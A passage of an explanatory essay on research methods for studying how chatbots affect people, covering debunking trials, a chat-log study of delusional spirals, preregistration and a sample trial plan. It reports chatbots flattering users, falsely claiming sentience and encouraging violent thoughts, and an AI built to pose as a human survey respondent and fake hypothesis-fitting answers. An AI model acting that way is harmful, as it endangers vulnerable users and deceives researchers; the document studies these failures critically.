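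The slider measures belief crudely. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined ratings from the public website where anyone can try the debunking chatbot. Users most often gave a rating of 100 both before and after the conversation, and answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100. The slider starts at 50, so someone who rates a theory at 90 and then clicks past the second question will seem to have dropped by 40 points. In a randomised trial, people in the control group make the same mistake, so comparing the groups cancels it out. The website has no control group, so the finding that 61% of its users became less certain is weak evidence of persuasion.

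Evidence that the change carries over to new events is mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, a second gunman was found near Trump. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the new incident. But the researchers had not preregistered that experiment. In the preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment, debunking had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting (−0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4), although it slightly lowered belief in conspiracies in general.

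None of these experiments observed what people did afterwards. In the second 2024 study, people who went through debunking said they were more willing to unfollow accounts promoting their theory, but their intention to join a protest supporting it did not fall significantly. The Kirk conversations had no effect on support for political violence, which was already very low. In the petition experiments, changes in attitude poorly predicted which approach got people to act, so it is risky to assume that a lower rating means different behaviour.

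### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

The conspiracy experiments reveal little about delusions, because participants gave up the beliefs the AI had promoted as soon as another AI corrected them. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change in response to conflicting evidence.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They recruited through a survey, public announcements, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them. They excluded logs that weren't in English, were hard to read or showed no sign of delusions, which left 19 users. One of the 19 had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

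The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A Gemini model then scored how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

To check the model, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves. The model agreed with the majority of human coders at a kappa of 0.57, close to the humans' agreement with one another (0.61). But agreement varied widely, and the kappa was only 0.08 for claims by the chatbot to have abilities it lacked. Two researchers read every message the model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 as suicidal but only 82 of 133 as violent. They did not search the unflagged messages in the same way, so nobody knows how many the model missed.

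More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. In a third of cases where users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts within its next few messages. The paper also gives a figure of 17% elsewhere, which seems to be the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

The logs prove that chatbots sent such messages to people in serious trouble. That is a safety failure whatever caused the delusions, and finding it didn't require a comparison group. Several other conclusions do:

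- **How common the harm is.** The researchers looked for people who had been harmed, so the sample can't show what share of users they represent.
- **Whether these conversations were unusual.** The most common form of sycophancy included summaries of what the user had just said, which a chatbot might write for anyone. Without logs from similar users who had no delusions, we can't tell whether 70% is high.
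- **What caused what.** Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send and receive them.

News coverage blurred these limits. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Moore's more careful view that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals. The study covers a huge number of messages from very few people, and thousands of messages from one person can't show how the next person will react.

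*DelusionEval* (2026) turned transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals into 677 test conversations and scored how current chatbots respond to them. It found that the chatbots still show behaviours typical of the spirals. Because every chatbot is given the same conversations, the test allows a fair comparison between models, which the original logs didn't. But the replies are a proxy outcome, since the test doesn't include a person who might be harmed.

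### Why trials miss rare harm

The month-long trials of chatbots found little average effect on well-being. That is compatible with severe harm to a few people, as it was in research on social media, and very rare harm is even harder to detect. If daily use of a chatbot triggered a severe delusion in one person in 10,000 within a month, the trial of warm and cold chatbots, with 2,028 people, would have had an 82% chance of including no such case. Even if its researchers had checked everyone and found none, the true risk could have been as high as 1 in 680, or nearly 150,000 people on a service with 100 million users.

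An average score is even less informative. If that one person in 10,000 scored five standard deviations higher on a scale of delusional thinking and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.0005 SD. A trial would need about 63 million people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

The trials may also miss the people most at risk, since someone on the edge of psychosis is unlikely to sign up for a month-long study, and an ethics board might not allow researchers to enrol them. Volunteers also used chatbots much less than some of the users in the chat-log study, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Most of the trials called for only five or ten minutes a day.

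Counting cases among users doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 3 in 10,000 adults develop psychosis for the first time each year, whatever they do online. A service with 100 million adult users would then have 30,000 new cases a year even if it harmed nobody, and many of those users would have told the chatbot about their delusions. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Researchers can use such notes to describe the problem, but not to separate cases the chatbot caused from cases in which it was merely present.

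### Designs that could measure it

A **case-control study** starts with people who already have the outcome. Researchers would find patients with a first episode of psychosis, choose similar people without psychosis as controls, and compare how both groups had used chatbots beforehand. If 10% of the controls were heavy users and heavy use doubled the odds of psychosis, about 18% of the patients would be heavy users. Roughly 280 patients and 280 controls would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A randomised trial would need about 235,000 people per group to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 cases in 10,000.

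Researchers shouldn't rely on people's memory of their use of chatbots, because patients who have read about "AI psychosis" may look back for conversations that could explain their illness. Early psychosis can also bring sleeplessness and isolation, which may lead people to spend their nights talking to a chatbot. Researchers therefore need chat logs from before the first symptoms, which often appear well before a diagnosis.

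**Linking chat logs to health records** would let researchers measure the actual risk, which a case-control study can't do by itself. With consent, they could follow a million users and count new diagnoses. If 3 in 10,000 developed psychosis in a year, and the 10% who were heavy users had twice the risk of the others, there would be about 55 cases among the 100,000 heavy users and 245 among the other 900,000. If heavy use caused the difference, it would account for about 27 extra cases per 100,000 heavy users. Researchers could then compare each case's transcripts with those of a few similar users without psychosis, which the chat-log study didn't do.

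Heavy users may still differ from light users in ways that don't appear in logs or health records. Comparing each person's weeks of heavy use with their other weeks would control for a family history of psychosis, but not for a sudden crisis.

A company could go further and randomise the introduction of a safeguard, such as stopping its chatbot from claiming to be sentient. It could give the safeguard to a random half of users a few months early, then compare later diagnoses between the two groups among users who consented to share their health records. A service with 100 million users could find 235,000 people per group, which a university laboratory could not. Moore and colleagues urge companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and to publish results whatever they show. Without the companies' logs, outside researchers could still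 run case-control studies using chat records that patients download themselves, but these would miss people who had deleted their conversations.

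## Preregistration and other safeguards for studies of AI influence

Many disputes over violent games and social media began when researchers chose a score, a control variable or a subgroup after seeing the data. Preregistration makes such choices visible, and with a Registered Report the journal also commits to publishing the study whatever the results.

### A survey accepted before the results

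Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein used this format in 2019 for *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, a survey of 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and an equal number of their carers.

Earlier surveys had usually asked young people how much they played, how violent their games were and how aggressive they were, so respondents who exaggerated their answers could create a correlation between violent play and aggression. Researchers also scored violent play in different ways. One large project in Singapore first combined three questions about the content of games, including one about players helping each other. A later paper from the project used four questions, two of them new, and a third paper used four without identifying them.

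Przybylski and Weinstein settled these choices in advance. Carers rated their adolescent's behaviour over the past month on five statements from a standard questionnaire, such as "Often fights with other children or bullies them", and left the room before the adolescent answered any questions. The adolescents named up to three games they had played most that month and estimated their daily time on each. A coder who didn't know the purpose of the study looked up the official European rating of every game. The researchers measured violent play as the time spent on games with a violence badge.

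They also decided how large an association would need to be to count. The best available estimate from earlier surveys was r = 0.21. A sample of 443 people would have given them a 99% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and they recruited more than twice that many. A reviewer of the plan suggested a second score based on the games' age ratings, and they added it. Reviewers of an ordinary paper can suggest such a change only after the researchers have their results.

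Adjusted for sex and the adolescents' own ratings of their aggressiveness, the association was r = 0.01 (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.10). The interval excludes 0.21 but includes the 0.059 and 0.078 that the rival teams found by pooling longitudinal studies.

In the survey, adolescents who agreed with the statement "I spend a lot of time playing video games" had higher aggression ratings (r = 0.25). Przybylski and Weinstein had included that statement only to check their measure of play, and they admit that without a preregistered plan they might have made this correlation the paper's main finding.

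### What the critics changed

Przybylski and Weinstein published their data, so critics could reanalyse it. Miles-Novelo's 2022 dissertation, *Media effects research*, which lists Craig Anderson as an adviser, makes nearly the same case as *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression*. Both found a link between violent games and aggression after recoding the games and dropping some controls, and both object to how the original study measured aggression.

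The objection to the controls is good because the adolescents had rated statements such as "Given enough provocation, I may hit another person", and a readiness to hit people could itself be an effect of violent games.

The correlations in the original article show how much this matters. Violent play correlated with carers' ratings at 0.078 before any adjustment. Boys played violent games more (r = 0.148) and had higher aggression ratings (r = 0.094). Adjusting for sex alone gives:

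(0.078 − 0.148 × 0.094) / √((1 − 0.148²)(1 − 0.094²)) ≈ 0.065

That is very close to the longitudinal estimates. The null result therefore depends on the adjustment for aggressiveness, which is right if aggressive adolescents choose violent games but not if the games made them aggressive. A survey taken at one time can't show which happened. But with or without the adjustment, the association is far below 0.21.

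The measures had other weaknesses. The five statements also cover lying and stealing, which aren't aggression, and carers don't see everything that happens at school. The adolescents still estimated their own playing time. The critics' work had a weakness too, because they chose their improvements after the null result was public.

Open data have not ended a similar argument over a two-year study of Czech adolescents. In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) respond to Zhaojun Teng and Brad Bushman's reanalysis of their study. The Czech team had scored each participant by the most violent of up to three games, while Teng and Bushman preferred the games' average violence multiplied by playing time. Both scores can mislead. The maximum ignores how long anyone plays. A mild game lowers the average, so someone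 who plays two very violent games (both rated 5) and one mild one (rated 1) averages 3.7, less than someone who plays only one game rated 4.

Lacko and colleagues also found what look like arithmetic errors in the reanalysis. One participant's games had scores of 2, 4 and 3, but the critics' file gave an average of 4 instead of 3. Across all participants, the critics' averages correlated with the correct ones at only about 0.88. Lacko and colleagues are defending their own work, but anyone can check the arithmetic. They concede that some of their results changed with the scoring, although no version consistently supported the theory that violent games cause aggression. Sharing data helps expose errors, but researchers still have to argue about which score is best.

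### The record of Registered Reports

*An Excess of Positive Results*, published in 2021, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

A 96% rate of positive results is implausibly high. If every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only 80% of results would be positive. If half the hypotheses were true, about 43% would be positive, including false positives, which is close to the rate for Registered Reports. Researchers choose whether to use that format and may prefer it for ideas they doubt or for repeating earlier studies, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all 52 points.

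Preregistration without advance review has a weaker record. Researchers compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, but their share of positive results wasn't clearly lower. Journals can still reject a preregistered study because its result is null, and reviewers may never compare the paper with the preregistered plan.

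Researchers can follow a preregistered plan and still use a bad measure. Satchell and colleagues preregistered the study that classified 69% of its participants as addicted to their friends. A plan can also be too vague to restrict anything. The prediction "chatbot use will increase dependence" lets researchers wait until they have the data before choosing the scale, the cut-off and the week to analyse.

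Departures from a plan are acceptable if readers know about them. Zhao and colleagues declared three departures in their study of people who gave up ChatGPT, so readers could judge each one. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, the researchers didn't apply the screening criteria as the article described, and the journal didn't warn readers until 2026.

### What social media research got wrong

In *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai, Przybylski and colleagues (2025) warn that research on AI and young people could repeat the mistakes of research on social media. They examined 25 reviews of technology and young people's mental health, chosen for the online attention they had received. Eleven of the 12 systematic reviews rated the quality of the studies they covered, but only four took those ratings into account in their main findings. These reviews may not be the best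 available, but they are the most likely to influence parents and politicians.

In their view, the research went wrong at every stage. Researchers looked for a single technological cause of a trend with many causes. They counted hours of "screen time", which lumps together homework, bullying and calls to grandparents. They seldom studied minorities or people in poorer countries. Most of the studies were correlational, but scientists and journalists described the results as effects.

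Official advice has also been based on weak evidence. The American Academy of Pediatrics used to recommend no screens before the age of two and at most two hours a day afterwards. It revised the rule in 2016, after a review found too little evidence for specific limits. The World Health Organization adopted similar limits in 2019.

Mansfield and colleagues consider self-reported time with AI "perhaps even more concerning" as a measure than self-reported time on social media. Developers are building AI into ordinary apps, so a pupil may use it in a search engine, a homework app and a game without opening a chatbot. People can't estimate how long they use AI if they don't know when they are using it. Mansfield and colleagues want records of behaviour across different AI applications, combined with users' reports of their experience.

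They suggest getting those records through data donation. Laws in the UK, California and Japan entitle people to a copy of their own data, which they can give to researchers. They also propose a shared collection of measures, a ranking of harms by severity, and continually updated reviews. Before choosing control variables, researchers would draw a diagram of what they think causes what. Such a diagram would have revealed the disagreement over aggressiveness in the violent-game survey before anyone ran the analysis.

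Data donation has its own selection problem. In the study that took ChatGPT away from participants for two weeks, only about half of them shared their records. Mansfield and colleagues also expect researchers to begin with interviews and observational data and move to large experiments later. That order makes sense for children, because researchers can't easily assign them to use a chatbot, but researchers have no reason to delay trials with adults.

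Przybylski and his co-author Matti Vuorre were contributing to a project between the Center for Open Science and Meta when the article appeared. They declared this and said that Meta had no power to approve their contributions. The declaration is useful to readers because the group's view that the evidence doesn't justify drastic policy on social media suits Meta, though the connection doesn't make the argument wrong.

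### What people think they are talking to

Random assignment can show that a conversation changed people's minds without showing why. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that trials alone don't show how people understand the AI they are talking to. If one person thinks it has consulted everything ever written and another thinks its makers programmed it to push their politics, the same argument will affect them differently.

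One study examined the transcripts of the 2024 experiments in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against conspiracy theories. Researchers usually expect people to trust a chatbot more if it seems human, but some participants who resisted attributed human faults to it and dismissed it as naive or gullible. One wrote that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Others refused to argue with a machine at all.

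These transcripts suggest questions that researchers wouldn't think to ask if they saw only the average change in belief. They can't show that seeing the AI as gullible caused anyone to resist, because people who have already decided to reject an argument may look for a fault in whoever makes it. The perceived source may also matter less than Wardle and colleagues think, since they cite an experiment in which AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people took it for a human. Researchers could test whether it matters by asking participants beforehand what they think of AI and by randomising the chatbot's description.

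Wardle and colleagues also say that a trial can't control its central variable, the conversation. In the 2024 experiments, one paragraph of instructions produced 1.4 million words. The chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method, without being told to. The experiments still give a valid estimate of the effect of those instructions with that model, but they don't show which part of the conversations caused the effect. Another model with the same instructions might behave quite differently.

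### When the treatment changes during the study

A company may change its product during an experiment, as a dispute over a Facebook study shows. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported the study, which they ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. Randomly chosen users saw the newest posts first instead of the ones Facebook's algorithm selected. Over three months these users saw more untrustworthy content than the control group, but their political attitudes did not differ significantly.

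In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm after the election, as an emergency measure to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group, which still had the algorithm, therefore saw less misinformation than usual for part of the study. The random assignment was sound, and the comparison describes those three months correctly, but readers could conclude, perhaps wrongly, that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

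A commercial chatbot can also easily change during a trial. ChatGPT-5's responses to simulated users with delusions changed between August and October 2025, so a trial that used it over that period would have averaged two different treatments. Researchers can prevent this by storing a model they run themselves, as Kirk and colleagues could with Llama 3.1. But a stored model goes out of date, and its effects may differ from those of the chatbots people use. If researchers need the commercial version, they can send it the same test messages every day and keep the replies to detect changes.

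In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a detailed preregistration template for experiments in which AI systems are the participants. Most of it also suits trials with people. Researchers would register the exact model version, the date of access, the settings that control randomness, and the full text of the instructions. They would also state how many versions of the instructions they had tried, how they will treat refusals, and which model will score the answers. Vaccaro also recommends keeping every input and output, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

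Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The AI systems showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on the model, the wording and the handling of outliers. A researcher could choose three models that happened to agree and present their agreement as proof that the result was robust.

Some economists think preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can repeat it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easier to keep trying versions until one works, and that shared code shows only the version the researchers kept. This is convincing for experiments on AI systems, but trying many sets of instructions beforehand is less of a problem in a trial with people. A team that tests 50 sets on simulated users and then tries the most persuasive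 one on new participants gets an unbiased estimate of that set's effect. Readers need to know about the other 49 only so that they don't mistake the result for the effect of a typical chatbot.

### When an AI codes the conversations

A month-long trial can produce hundreds of thousands of messages, so researchers often have a language model label them. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often such labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, comparing each conclusion with the one that human labels supported.

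The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small models did so half the time. The models missed real differences more often than they produced false ones. The error rate was highest for results close to the 5% significance threshold, at nearly 70%. Some of those errors will have been small shifts across the threshold, like those among the noise-blast scores in the FIFA experiment.

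By choosing among the models and a handful of prompt wordings, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and reverse the direction of 68% of the real differences. Yet the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their analysis could explain. Both findings can be true if rewording changes the labels unpredictably, because careful wording would then do little to reduce errors on average, but a researcher who tried many wordings would still have many results to choose from.

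A labeller can be accurate overall and still create a false difference between groups. Suppose 10% of both text and voice conversations show signs of dependence, and an AI labeller detects 80% of them in each group. Among conversations without such signs, it wrongly flags more in voice than in text because people are chattier when they speak: 10% compared with 5%.

| | Text | Voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
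| Conversations that show dependence | 10% | 10% |
| Correctly flagged | 8% | 8% |
| Wrongly flagged | 4.5% | 9% |
| Total flagged | 12.5% | 17% |

The labeller is correct about 91% of the time. With one conversation from each of 1,000 people per group, the false difference of 4.5 points would be statistically significant (p = 0.004). Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones Baumann and colleagues tested, but they can still produce a false difference if their mistakes are more common in one group than in the other.

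Researchers can check this by having people label a random sample of conversations from each group without knowing which group each conversation came from. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and AI labels without a statistical correction. Corrections reduced false positives but made researchers miss many more real effects. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering the model and prompt and reporting every combination tried. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to preregister the plan for coding transcripts too.

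### When an AI answers the survey

Researchers also need to know that their participants are people. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system that completes online surveys while keeping a consistent identity. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. It could infer the researchers' hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

AI respondents that ignore the treatment dilute an effect. If they make up 10% of both groups, a true effect of 0.20 SD shrinks to 0.18 SD. AI respondents that guess the hypothesis and answer to fit it are a bigger problem, because they can create a false effect. If they make up 5% of each group, and those in the treatment group answer 1 SD higher than those in the control group, the false effect is 0.05 SD, which is larger than the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion on real voters.

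People may also use a chatbot to write their survey answers, a particular problem in deactivation experiments. The control group can still use AI to fill in the survey while the treatment group is giving it up, so the two groups' answers may differ for reasons unrelated to loneliness. Attention checks are now a poor defence against this. Researchers can recruit from a list of known people, such as patients or registered voters, confirm identities by video call, and rely on logs for the main outcome.

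### A plan for a dependence trial

A hypothetical trial tests whether a warm chatbot that seeks a relationship is harder to give up than a plain one. Participants use one version for eight weeks. In the ninth week, the researchers ask everyone to stop using it but leave it available. Everyone gets the same payment whether or not they stop.

| Item | What the researchers commit to |
| --- | --- |
| Estimand (the quantity they want to estimate) | The average difference in days of use in week nine between people assigned to the warm version and people assigned to the plain one, however much they used it before. The population is adults who already discuss personal matters with a chatbot every week. |
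| Primary outcome | The number of days in week nine, from 0 to 7, on which a person sends at least one message |
| Smallest effect of interest | Half a day |
| Sample size | 600 people in each group |
| Control | The same model with the same memory and message limits, and instructions to be polite but impersonal |
| Logs | The time of every message and, with consent, phone records of other chatbot apps |
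| Attrition rule | Everyone stays in their assigned group. People who quit the surveys still count, because the logs show whether they used the chatbot. Only people who withdraw their data count as missing. |
| Model record | Stored model weights, full instructions, settings and software versions, plus replies to 50 fixed test messages every night. Any unavoidable change reaches both groups on the same day. |

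The logs don't fully solve the problem of construct validity, because people may return to the chatbot just because it is useful. The researchers therefore commit in advance to how they will describe each result. If only the days of use differ, they will say that the warm version was harder to give up. They will call it dependence only if the warm group also reports more trouble with sleep, work or friendships. Requiring both results can't increase the risk of a false positive.

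An average difference as small as half a day could mean that the warm version made one person in 14 come back on all seven days and affected nobody else. The researchers will also report how many people in each group came back on at least five days, in case a few serious cases account for the difference.

The sample size needed depends on how much people vary. If a pilot finds a standard deviation of 2.5 days, a difference of half a day is an effect size of d = 0.2. If each group starts with 600 people and 7% withdraw their data, the remaining 558 per group give about a 92% chance of detecting a true difference of half a day. If there is no difference, the 90% confidence interval has about a 91% chance of lying entirely between −0.5 and 0.5 days. If it does, the researchers can say that any effect is too small to matter. If the interval includes both zero and half a day, they will call the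 result inconclusive.

The 7% limit comes from the worst case, in which 7% of each group is missing, and the missing people in one group would all have used the chatbot every day and those in the other never. The difference between the groups would then shift by 0.07 × 7, or 0.49 days. Any more missing data could create or hide the smallest effect of interest. The researchers will report this worst-case range whatever the result.

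The researchers will recruit participants by post and confirm each person's identity by video call. An independent clinician will watch for signs of serious harm and can take a participant off the chatbot, but won't see the comparison between the groups. If the researchers use an AI to label conversations, they will register its version, prompt and threshold, have people label 300 randomly chosen conversations from each group, and present the results as exploratory.

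The trial can't show whether chatbots in general cause dependence, because both groups use one. A group that kept a diary instead of using a chatbot could help answer the questions about sleep, work and friendships, but its members would have no chatbot to give up in week nine.
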